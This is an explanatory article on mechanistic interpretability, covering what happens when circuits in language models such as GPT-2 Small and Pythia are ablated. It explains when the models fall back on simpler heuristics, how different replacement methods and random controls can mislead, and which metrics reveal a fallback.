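# Fallback behaviour in language models after a circuit is removed

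## What can happen when part of a language model is removed

Given the text "1 2 3", a trained language model will normally predict that 4 comes next. Researchers can disable the components inside the model that do the counting and run the same text again. The model may then predict 3, which is wrong but is what the simple rule "repeat the most recent number" would produce.

Errors of this sort arise in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A standard experiment is to remove part of a network and infer what that part did from the errors that follow. Systematic errors may come from a second, simpler computation that was present all along, or they may be an artefact of the damage. Most of the evidence comes from short, formulaic prompts and from small models with public weights. These are mainly GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter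 model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, that token is about twenty times as probable.

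The models in question are transformers. Text enters a transformer as a vector of numbers at each token position, the embedding, and the layers then modify these vectors in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated the vector at each position as a running sum, the residual stream. Every component reads from the sum and adds its own output to it, so that after the last layer

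final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

One more matrix converts the final vector at the last position into logits. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much any single component contributed to the logit of 4 or of 3. This calculation is a little idealised because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors along the way.

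Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one (it "attends" to the positions with high weights) and adds a transformed copy of what it finds there to the current position. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them in plain language as enriching the stream with new concepts. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP.

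A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit more strictly as the smallest part of the model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task, meaning that the behaviour stays the same when a researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit. Such circuits often contain less than 5 per cent of the model's connections.

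Ablating a component removes its contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Every later component that reads from the residual stream receives an altered sum, so its own output may change too. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing the component and of any resulting changes in later components.

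### Induction heads and the repeated-name task

A recurring example in research on this question is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and defines the head by two properties that can be measured on random repeated text. The head attends to the token that came after the earlier A (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of that token (copying).

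One head cannot do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at the start, so a head in an earlier layer must first record at B's position that A came before it. Without these previous-token heads, the induction heads have nothing to match. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model lowered accuracy on artificial induction prompts from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40 per cent. However, the baseline is very low, and in OLMoE, another of the three models tested, removing random heads also lowered accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent, so the result for that model is much less informative.

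The second example is the repeated-name task, called indirect object identification in the literature. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, observed that three steps solve it: list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that does roughly this. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it shifts the attention of a last group, the Name Mover Heads, away from John. These heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now Mary.

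Researchers score the task by the logit difference, here the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. In intact GPT-2 Small, it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. Many other words can follow "gave a drink to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

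After part of the model is removed, it may fall back on one of several simple rules, which don't all predict the same next word in this sentence. "Repeat the most recent name" and "repeat the most frequent name" both give John, so an answer of John doesn't show which one the model follows. The induction rule gives neither name. The current token is "to", and the earlier "to" came before "the store", so an induction head at the end of the prompt would promote "the". A damaged model could therefore fall back on induction without changing the difference between the scores for Mary and John.

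### Four outcomes of an ablation

Simple rules like these, which often give the right token without doing the full task, are called heuristics. Fallback is a systematic shift, after an ablation, towards the answer that an identifiable simpler rule would give. A single prediction of 3 after "1 2 3" is weak evidence of fallback. If the same ablated model also predicts 7 after "5 6 7" and 9 after "7 8 9", its wrong answers all match the rule "repeat the last number", which is much less likely to happen by accident.

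Fallback is one of four things that can happen when part of a language model is removed. The logits below are invented examples for the prompt "1 2 3" and an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| State of the model | "4" | "3" | "8" | "the" | Logit of 4 minus logit of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +3 | 95% | 5% |
| Right answer survives | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +2 | 88% | 12% |
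| Errors follow a simpler rule | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 5% | 93% |
| Indifference between the candidates | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| General breakdown | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 8% |

Language models can still perform a task after part of the model is removed more often than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. This is self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of an ablation's effect. The ability to count is also hard to remove. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, had to remove some 40 to 80 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, before it failed on most prompts like "1 2 3".

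Removing one part of a model can also change its answers on some prompts and not others. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the repeated-name task in three Pythia models and replaced the output of the head that did most to keep the right name ahead of the repeated one. The right name still ranked above the repeated one on 78 per cent of prompts in the 160-million-parameter model, 90 per cent at 410 million and 99 per cent at one billion.

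The same work contains a good case of indifference. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the residual stream of the 160-million-parameter model at the second mention of the repeated name, in three consecutive layers, and the average logit difference went from +3.790 to −0.333. The change of sign makes this a reversal by the usual definition, but it is weak evidence of a fallback to the repeated name. The wrong name became only about 1.4 times as probable as the right one, whereas in the intact model the right one was about 44 times as probable as the wrong one. Overwriting the same place with random numbers of the same overall size gave −0.336. This suggests that the ablation destroyed the information that distinguishes the two names and left little in its place. However, an average near zero could also arise if the model strongly favoured Mary on many prompts and John on as many others.

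General breakdown can reduce accuracy on a task as much as the loss of a specific skill. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing the five heads in OLMo 1B that seemed most specific to continuing a sequence cut accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing random heads from the same layer also cut it by 40.7. All five heads were in the first layer, which does the initial processing of the input, so damage there affects much more than continuing sequences. The equivalent experiment in Pythia 1B gave a cleaner result, with accuracy falling by 38.1 points when the chosen heads were removed and by 3.4 when random ones were.

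A model's output after a removal does not always fit a single rule. Lan and colleagues removed the heads Llama-2-7B uses for month sequences and prompted it for the months of the year. It produced January, February, February, March, April, May, August, August. Two of the errors repeat the previous month, as a copying rule would predict, but the jump from May to August and the steps that are still correct do not fit that rule.

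### What makes one rule lower than another

Researchers often describe fallback as a drop from a higher-level rule to a lower-level one, where a rule's level is how much of the context and its structure it uses. The small models of Elhage and colleagues illustrate these levels. A transformer with no layers sees only the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention, it can combine the current token with one earlier token. With two, it can have induction heads, whose rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The repeated-name rule is higher still because it must compare all the names in the sentence. By the same standard, "repeat the last number" is a lower-level rule than "continue the sequence" because it ignores every number but one.

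The ladder gives the minimum number of layers a rule needs, not the rule's location in a model with layers to spare. Simple rules therefore need not be in earlier layers than sophisticated ones, although that order would fit a 2025 proposal, summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), that early layers make statistical guesses and later layers refine them with context. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found heads with strong prefix matching scattered across the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 Small's repeated-name circuit, the order is close to the reverse, since the heads that signal which name to avoid are in layers 7 and 8, and the Name Mover Heads, which do the plain copying, are in layers 9 and 10.

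Ranking rules by simplicity is a judgement made by whoever describes them, and the right ranking is sometimes not obvious. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes induction heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. When a few of the token-copying heads were removed, models that had to repeat a sentence word for word paraphrased it instead, and one model rewrote a snippet of code in a different style without changing what the code did. The change in behaviour was orderly, but it was not a "fallback" in the sense used here, because hardly anyone would call a rule that works on meaning simpler than one that works on surface form.

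### Held down, outvoted or created by the damage

Suppose an ablated model answers 3 after "1 2 3", and also repeats the last number in many other sequences. Where does the 3 come from?

The counting circuit may have been suppressing the fallback prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that works this way. Its main role is to lower the probability of tokens that earlier components are about to copy from the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers promote "love", and the head reduces its probability, which makes "war" more likely. If the counting circuit includes this kind of suppression, removing the circuit raises the probability of a prediction that was already there.

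The circuit may instead raise the logit of 4 without affecting the logit of 3. One set of components adds 6 to the logit of 3, and the circuit brings the logit of 4 up to 9. Without the circuit, 3 has the highest logit, even though its own logit hasn't changed. The fallback row in the table fits this pattern, since the logit of 3 is 6 in both the intact and the ablated model and only the logit of 4 differs.

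The remaining possibility is that the ablation created the answer. After an ablation, later components receive sums that may be unlike any they received in training, and they could give 3 a high score that no part of the intact model would have given it. A rise in the logit of 3 from 6 to 8 would not show that this had happened, because the logit would also rise if the circuit had been suppressing the 3.

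## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Every ablation is also a substitution, because later components still receive some vector in place of the removed component's output, even if that vector is all zeros. If A(x) is the output of component A on prompt x, an ablation runs the model on x with some other vector, a, in place of A(x). Ablation methods differ in which vector they use for a.

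*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways the substitution can do harm, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that A(x) carried about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement a carries information of its own, so that the rest of the model processes x as if it were a different prompt, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion can expose a heuristic the model already had, because a wrong answer that comes from spoofing is an artefact of the replacement.

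### Zeros and averages

The simplest choice is zero ablation, a = 0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains what this removes by splitting a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is its output on this prompt minus that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation sets a = μ and removes only δ(x).

A head's average output can itself help the model do the task. Every right answer in the repeated-name task is a name, so part of what a head contributes may be a push towards names in general. Mean ablation keeps that push, whereas zero ablation removes it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation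 to those who take that mechanism as given and study which name the model outputs.

Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on what replaces its signal. One example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that connection's signal with the one from another prompt therefore changes nothing the model uses. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positional information, so only this method identifies the connection as part of the circuit.

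Both methods can mislead a researcher who is looking for fallback. After zero ablation, the model may no longer tend to output a number, which would hide a fallback to "repeat the last number" even if the components behind that rule are intact. Zero may also be a value that the component never takes, and later components can react to it by producing a new answer. Mean ablation disrupts the model less, but it preserves any effect that the component has equally on every prompt. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "the" by 2 in all the prompts about people going to the store. Its average output also lowers that logit by 2, so mean ablation would keep the suppression and could hide a fallback to the induction rule, whose answer in those prompts is "the".

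### Borrowing from another prompt

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt x′ drawn at random, so a = A(x′). Counterfactual ablation instead uses a deliberately edited version of x, so a = A(π(x)), where π is the editing rule, such as changing the names. Both methods insert values the component can produce, which makes abnormal behaviour later in the model less likely. However, these values may carry the other prompt's answer.

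Suppose that, on the prompt in which John gives Mary a drink, the Name Mover Heads add 3 to the logit of Mary and the rest of the model gives the two names equal logits. A researcher replaces the heads' output with their output on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The heads now add 3 to the logit of John, and the logit difference goes from +3 to −3. This change comes from inserting the right answer to the other prompt, but it can be mistaken for a fallback to the repeated name. The same problem is easy to miss in counting. The right answer after "0 1 2" is 3, so a counting head's output from that prompt promotes 3, which is also what "repeat the last number" predicts after "1 2 3".

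A neutral prompt avoids this. For the repeated-name task, researchers fill the template with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each component's output over such prompts, separately for each position in the template:

a = average of A(x′) over neutral prompts x′

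In the invented example, the Name Mover Heads would now add the same amount to Mary and to John, and the logit difference would be 0. If such an experiment gave −3 instead, some other part of the model would have to be favouring John. An average over ordinary repeated-name prompts would also favour no particular name, but it would keep what those prompts share, including any signal that one name occurs twice.

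The average has to cover enough prompts. A single neutral prompt introduces its own names, so a name such as Gary or Nora could become the top prediction. An average over only a handful of prompts still contains traces of those names. Wang and colleagues used about seven examples per template. Miller and colleagues found that the measured performance of the repeated-name circuit kept rising as they added three-name prompts to the average.

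### One scale for all the replacements

How far does each method push the model towards the wrong answer? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out a scale for this. Their models judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one attribute. They intervened on single neurons, whose activity is one number. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the statement under test. Inserting the value v then gives a dose of

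λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the signal that separates the two answers, and a dose of −1 replaces that signal with the partner's. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
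| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Mean of a balanced set (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a set that is three-quarters true (5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Value from a random statement | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

Zero lies beyond the false statement's value of 2, so zero ablation pushes every answer towards "false". A researcher who tested only true statements would see a strong, consistent reversal and might mistake it for a fallback. Testing false statements as well would show that their answers also move towards "false".

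The balanced mean is neutral in this example, but real pairs have different midpoints. Because the formula divides by Δ, a small mismatch between the mean and a pair's midpoint becomes a large dose when a neuron's two values are close together. The largest dose in the data had a magnitude of 5.1. A random donor from a balanced set is equally likely to produce no change or a full swap, so an average effect near zero can hide strong effects in opposite directions.

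The scale also helps to interpret reversals. If the inserted value does not depend on which answer is right, it can erase the neuron's signal but cannot reverse it for both true and false statements. If a model gives the wrong answer to both kinds after a fixed replacement, its preference must come from another route, possibly a heuristic. A partner swap does not support this inference, because the swap itself reverses the signal. The argument assumes that later components respond in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found this to be roughly true for doses between −1 and +1 in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, though mostly on this one task. For attention heads the argument is only suggestive, because a head outputs a whole vector.

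### Searching for the least harmful constant

Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own proposal, replaces the component's output with the constant that disturbs the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the prompts x

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with a in the component's place, and L measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for a*, so it was estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

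Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. The same is true of zeros, the mean and a randomly drawn donor. None of these can do less damage on average than a*, since a* is the best constant and a random donor's average damage is an average over constants. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of a* comes from spoofing. This extra damage was large on the repeated-name task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean and 31.7 per cent as much as an average over prompts with random other names. That last, neutral average therefore does about as much damage overall as the ordinary mean, but it has the advantage of not favouring either candidate.

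Optimal ablation is a good measure of how much a component matters, but on its own it is poor at detecting fallback. The search favours constants that keep the output close to the intact model's, and these constants also suppress rival answers. If the answer to most prompts is 4, a constant that always promotes 4 would score well and could hide a fallback to 3. This risk is inferred from the definition rather than shown by experiment, and using prompts with many different right answers should reduce it.

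### Whole components or single connections

Replacing a whole component's output affects every later component. The alternative is to alter what a single later component reads. If R(x) is the sum that head B normally reads, cutting the connection from A to B gives B the sum

R(x) − A(x) + a

while everything else goes on reading R(x).

The choice of what to remove matters for fallback because a circuit and a heuristic may share parts. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains previous-token heads and induction heads as well as the Name Mover Heads, which copy names. Removing the whole circuit also removes some of the heads the model would use to fall back on induction. Cutting only the connections into the Name Mover Heads would disable the name-copying and leave those other heads in place.

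The best-known score for the repeated-name circuit depends on this choice. Wang and colleagues obtained it from the reverse of a fallback experiment: they kept the circuit and replaced the output of everything outside it with neutral averages. The score is the share of the intact model's logit difference that survives:

score = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

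In the original test, the circuit alone produced 87 per cent of the full model's gap between the two names. The circuit was defined as a set of connections, but the test replaced whole components, so some connections outside the circuit kept running. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit instead, the median was well over 100 per cent. The excluded connections must, on balance, have been narrowing the gap.

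The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations at every token position rather than only at the positions the circuit specifies. It also fell when they used individual three-name prompts instead of averages, although that difference was statistically clear only for whole components. They advise matching the test to the claim, so that a researcher who describes a circuit as connections at particular positions also ablates connections at those positions.

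A coding error can make even the removal of a single head go wrong. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, and a matrix then mixes them before they enter the residual stream. Setting a head's slice to zero before the mixing removes that head, but doing so afterwards removes a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared the two on a copying task in GPT-2 Small. The effects of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

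### How much to remove, and what to compare it with

Removing too few components may leave another route that can still do the task, while removing too many may break the model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* has an example from the repeated-name task in Pythia 1B. Averaging out the heads that attend most to the right name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and averaging out the heads that attend most to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Averaging out both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and moved the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. The paper's conclusion that the model now actively prefers the repeated name seems too strong, since a difference of −0.47 makes the wrong name only about 1.6 times as probable as the right one.

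A larger set does more damage of every kind, so the effect of a removal needs a baseline. The usual one is a matched random control, in which the researcher ablates the same number of other components from the same layers with the same kind of replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, matched their controls by number and by type of component, and measured

necessity = (accuracy after the random removal − accuracy after the circuit's removal) / intact accuracy

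Component type matters because an MLP layer is not equivalent to an attention head. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, MLP layers were about 4 per cent of the components but up to 41 per cent of a circuit, so a control set made up mostly of heads would not have been a fair comparison.

Li and Subramani selected circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task, and tested them on 200 others. Removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing its random control. They then removed the circuits of other tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. A set of components can therefore do more damage than a random control just because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. Circuits made of individual MLP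 neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of those neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

In a fallback experiment, removing another task's circuit is a stricter control than removing a random set of components. If removing the circuit for multiple-choice questions also makes the model repeat the last number, the repetition is not evidence about counting.

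The number of random draws matters as well. Huang compared five selected heads with 1,000 random sets from the same layers and computed

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of draws and k is how many of them did at least as much damage as the selected heads. None did, so p was about 0.001. But the heads' effect was not reliably specific to copying. Compared with their effect on an arithmetic task, p was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun. Huang also saved computation by removing heads one at a time and averaging the effects, for the selected heads and the controls alike. This is a fair comparison of individual heads, but it cannot predict what happens when all five go at once, since the remaining components may compensate differently.

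### Why damage to the first layer misleads

A control with too few random draws can look much better than it is. In the sequence result for OLMo 1B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, compared with 40.7 for random heads in the same layer. The 80.5-point loss took accuracy to zero, so accuracy could not have registered any further damage. The 40.7-point loss came from a single random draw. When *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* repeated the control with ten draws, the average loss was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The loss from removing the selected heads was only 1.3 standard deviations above that average, and by Huang's formula ten draws can never give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

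All five heads were in the first layer, where attention works directly on the token embeddings, so removing almost any five heads there leaves the model with a poor representation of its input. The resulting errors could easily resemble fallback. For example, the model may lose the information about how "1", "2" and "3" are related but keep the information about which came last, and so repeat the last number. This would be a real shift towards the simpler rule, but it would not be evidence of a counting circuit, because removing random heads from the layer would have much the same effect.

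More random draws also weakened the result for Pythia 1B, which had looked cleaner. The single draw had caused a drop of only 3.4 points, but ten draws caused an average drop of 21.0, with a standard deviation of 29.5. One of them caused a drop of 73 points, almost twice as much as the selected heads did. Pythia's selected heads were spread over five layers from the second to the ninth, so the problem is not confined to the first layer, although the study's warning is mainly about the first two.

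Random removals also provided a convincing control in the same model. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the five selected heads, which were in the fifth to twelfth layers, cut accuracy by 69 points. Each of ten random removals from the same layers cut it by 0.0 points.

### A procedure

1. **Choose the prompts.** Use prompts that the intact model gets right and on which the right answer, the heuristic's answer and other plausible errors are all different tokens. Vary the right answer, balance the order of the names or items, and write a neutral version of each template.

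2. **Select the components on one part of the data.** Rank them by the effect of removing them and not only by where they attend. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attended to the right city in a question about where someone lives raised accuracy from 49 to 86.4 per cent. Repeat the selection for each model, because *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared four tasks in three models and found no two cases in which the same group of heads mattered most to a similar degree.

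3. **Freeze the selection.** Before running the held-out prompts, write down the components or connections, the token positions, the size of the set and the answer that would count as fallback. Check in the code that the ablation changes the chosen component's output and no other head's.

4. **Pick two replacement methods that fail in different ways.** A neutral average is a good first choice. Zero ablation is a useful second one, because it also removes the constant part of the output that the average leaves in place. If the rival answer appears under only one of them, find out what that replacement removes or inserts before calling the result a fallback.

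5. **Run the controls on the held-out prompts.** Remove at least a hundred random sets, each matched to the selected one in size, type and layer, and each as a whole. Remove another task's circuit too. Record the score of the heuristic's answer in every run as well as accuracy, since a random removal that also promotes that answer is the most direct evidence against a specific fallback.

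## Measuring what the model predicts after the removal

Suppose two ablations, A and B, each cut a model's accuracy on counting prompts from 95 to 20 per cent. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, so it does not measure which wrong answers the model gives. After ablation A, most of the wrong answers repeat the last number, whereas after B they are various unrelated tokens, so only A has produced a fallback.

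The logits reveal the difference. Those below are invented, for the prompt "1 2 3" and a vocabulary of four tokens.

| State of the model | "4" (right) | "3" (heuristic) | "8" (unrelated) | "the" (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| After ablation A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| After ablation B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

### Prompts on which the rules disagree

A fallback shows up only on prompts where the heuristic and the full task give different tokens. After "5 5 5", continuing the sequence and repeating the last number both give 5, so a model that could only repeat numbers would still answer correctly. The prompt "1 2 3" separates those two rules, but continuing the sequence and adding one to the last number both give 4. The prompt "2 4 6" separates all three, because continuing gives 8, adding one gives 7 and repeating gives 6.

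*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Pythia models prefer "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". A model might do fairly well with the rule "agree with the nearest noun", or with the even simpler rule "always choose the singular".

| Prompt | Right answer | Nearest noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|
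| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is |

If a model wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", the error is consistent with two heuristics, matching the verb to the nearest noun and always using a singular verb. Two other prompts can distinguish them, because only the nearest-noun rule fails on "The key to the cabinets" and only the always-singular rule fails on "The keys to the cabinets".

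If each prompt is scored separately, a model that always chooses the singular gets half of a balanced set right, which looks like guessing. Yao and colleagues count a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gets both the singular and the plural version right, so an always-singular model scores zero. Early in training, their models always preferred the singular, and all scored below 2 per cent.

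### Comparing the right answer with the heuristic's

If z(c) is the logit of the correct token and z(h) is the logit of the heuristic's token, the logit difference is

LD = z(c) − z(h)

Forced-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which LD is above zero. It ignores every other token in the vocabulary, so it can be very misleading. At an early stage of training, Pythia 160M had a forced-choice accuracy of 31.7 per cent on the repeated-name task, which means it usually ranked the repeated name above the right one. Dahiya and Blondin also looked at the full output and found that the repeated name had an average probability of only 2.4 per cent, and the right name 1.2 per cent. On 98.67 per cent of prompts, the highest-scoring token was neither name.

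The logit difference also measures how strong the preference is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the other common measures, partly because it suits the way transformers add their components' outputs together. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. A component that raises all names' logits equally has no effect on it. The logit difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because both tokens share the same softmax denominator. When the candidates are several tokens long, a researcher can therefore add up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens and compare the totals, as Dahiya and Blondin did for two-token names.

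The logit difference can fall because the right token's logit fell or because the logit of the heuristic's token rose. It also moves towards zero when damage flattens the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits as well. Logits have no fixed zero point, so it helps to subtract each run's average logit over the vocabulary before comparing runs.

To express the effect of an ablation as a fraction, researchers divide the new logit difference by the old one:

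r = LD after ablation / LD of the intact model

The necessity score that Yao and colleagues use is one minus this ratio:

necessity = 1 − r = (LD intact − LD after ablation) / LD intact

A score of 0 means that the ablation had no effect, 1 means that it removed the model's preference for the right token over the wrong one, and a score above 1 means that it reversed that preference. A negative score means that the ablation strengthened the preference. Overwriting the second mention of the repeated name in Dahiya and Blondin's fully trained model scores 1.09, a slight reversal.

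The score has three weaknesses:

- It can be high when no answer changes. If an ablation removes 90 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt, necessity is 0.9 and forced-choice accuracy is still 100 per cent. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) therefore reports a fractional fall in the logit difference alongside the share of predictions that flip.
- It is unstable when the intact difference is small. A change from +0.1 to −0.4 gives a necessity of 5. Averaging LD over all the prompts before dividing, as Yao and colleagues do, stops a few such prompts from dominating.
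- Other work uses the same word for other quantities. Li and Subramani's necessity, for example, is based on accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable.

Experiments that insert activations from a partner prompt often use another scale. Yao and colleagues divide the change in LD by the difference between the model's LD on the original prompt and its LD on the partner, subtracting the same token in both. If the LD is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the partner, a complete swap scores 1 on this scale but 2 on the necessity scale.

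### Looking beyond two candidates

Dahiya and Blondin added a third name, one that did not appear in the prompt, and measured the three-name margin:

margin = z(c) − max(z(h), z(u))

Here z(u) is the logit of the unrelated name. The margin is a stricter test because the logit difference can improve when the repeated name's logit falls, even if an unrelated name overtakes the right one. Replacing the heads that copied the repeated name early in training clearly improved the logit difference in all four models, but the improvement in the margin was clearly above zero in only two.

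For detecting a fallback, it is more useful to put the heuristic's token first:

heuristic's margin = z(h) − max(z(c), z(u))

This measure is positive only if the heuristic's token has a higher logit than both the correct token and the unrelated one. It still depends on the choice of unrelated token. If a researcher picked one whose logit stayed very low after ablation B, the result would be +2, the same as after ablation A.

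The rank and probability of the heuristic's token in the full vocabulary do not depend on that choice. Ranks vary widely between prompts, so the median is usually more informative than the mean. In the early Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin examined, the repeated name had a median rank of 7 and a mean of 14.9, and the correct name had a median of 13 and a mean of 29.4.

Probabilities are harder to interpret because they respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. A probability near zero has almost no room to fall. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed all the names in repeated-name prompts, which left the original right answer with a probability of 0.0005. They then restored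 the original outputs of individual heads to look for two heads that make the right name less likely. They could detect both heads using the logit difference, but neither using probability.

The same problem occurs near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. The change is less than one percentage point, yet the token's logit must rise by 9.22 to produce it. Log-odds avoid both problems:

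log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If all the other logits stay the same, a token's log-odds rise by exactly as much as its logit.

Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 2 bits when four tokens split it equally. A rise in entropy after an ablation suggests general damage. Entropy doesn't show which token the model prefers, so a model that falls back confidently on a wrong answer can have the same entropy as one that is confidently right.

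Applied to the invented logits, with "8" as the unrelated candidate, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Intact | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Forced choice between 4 and 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Logit difference | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Ablated-to-intact ratio | 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Necessity | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Three-name margin | +3 | −2 | −5 |
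| Heuristic's margin | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| Rank of 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of 3 | 4.7% | 86.2% | 4.2% |
| Log-odds of 3 | −3.0 | +1.8 | −3.1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

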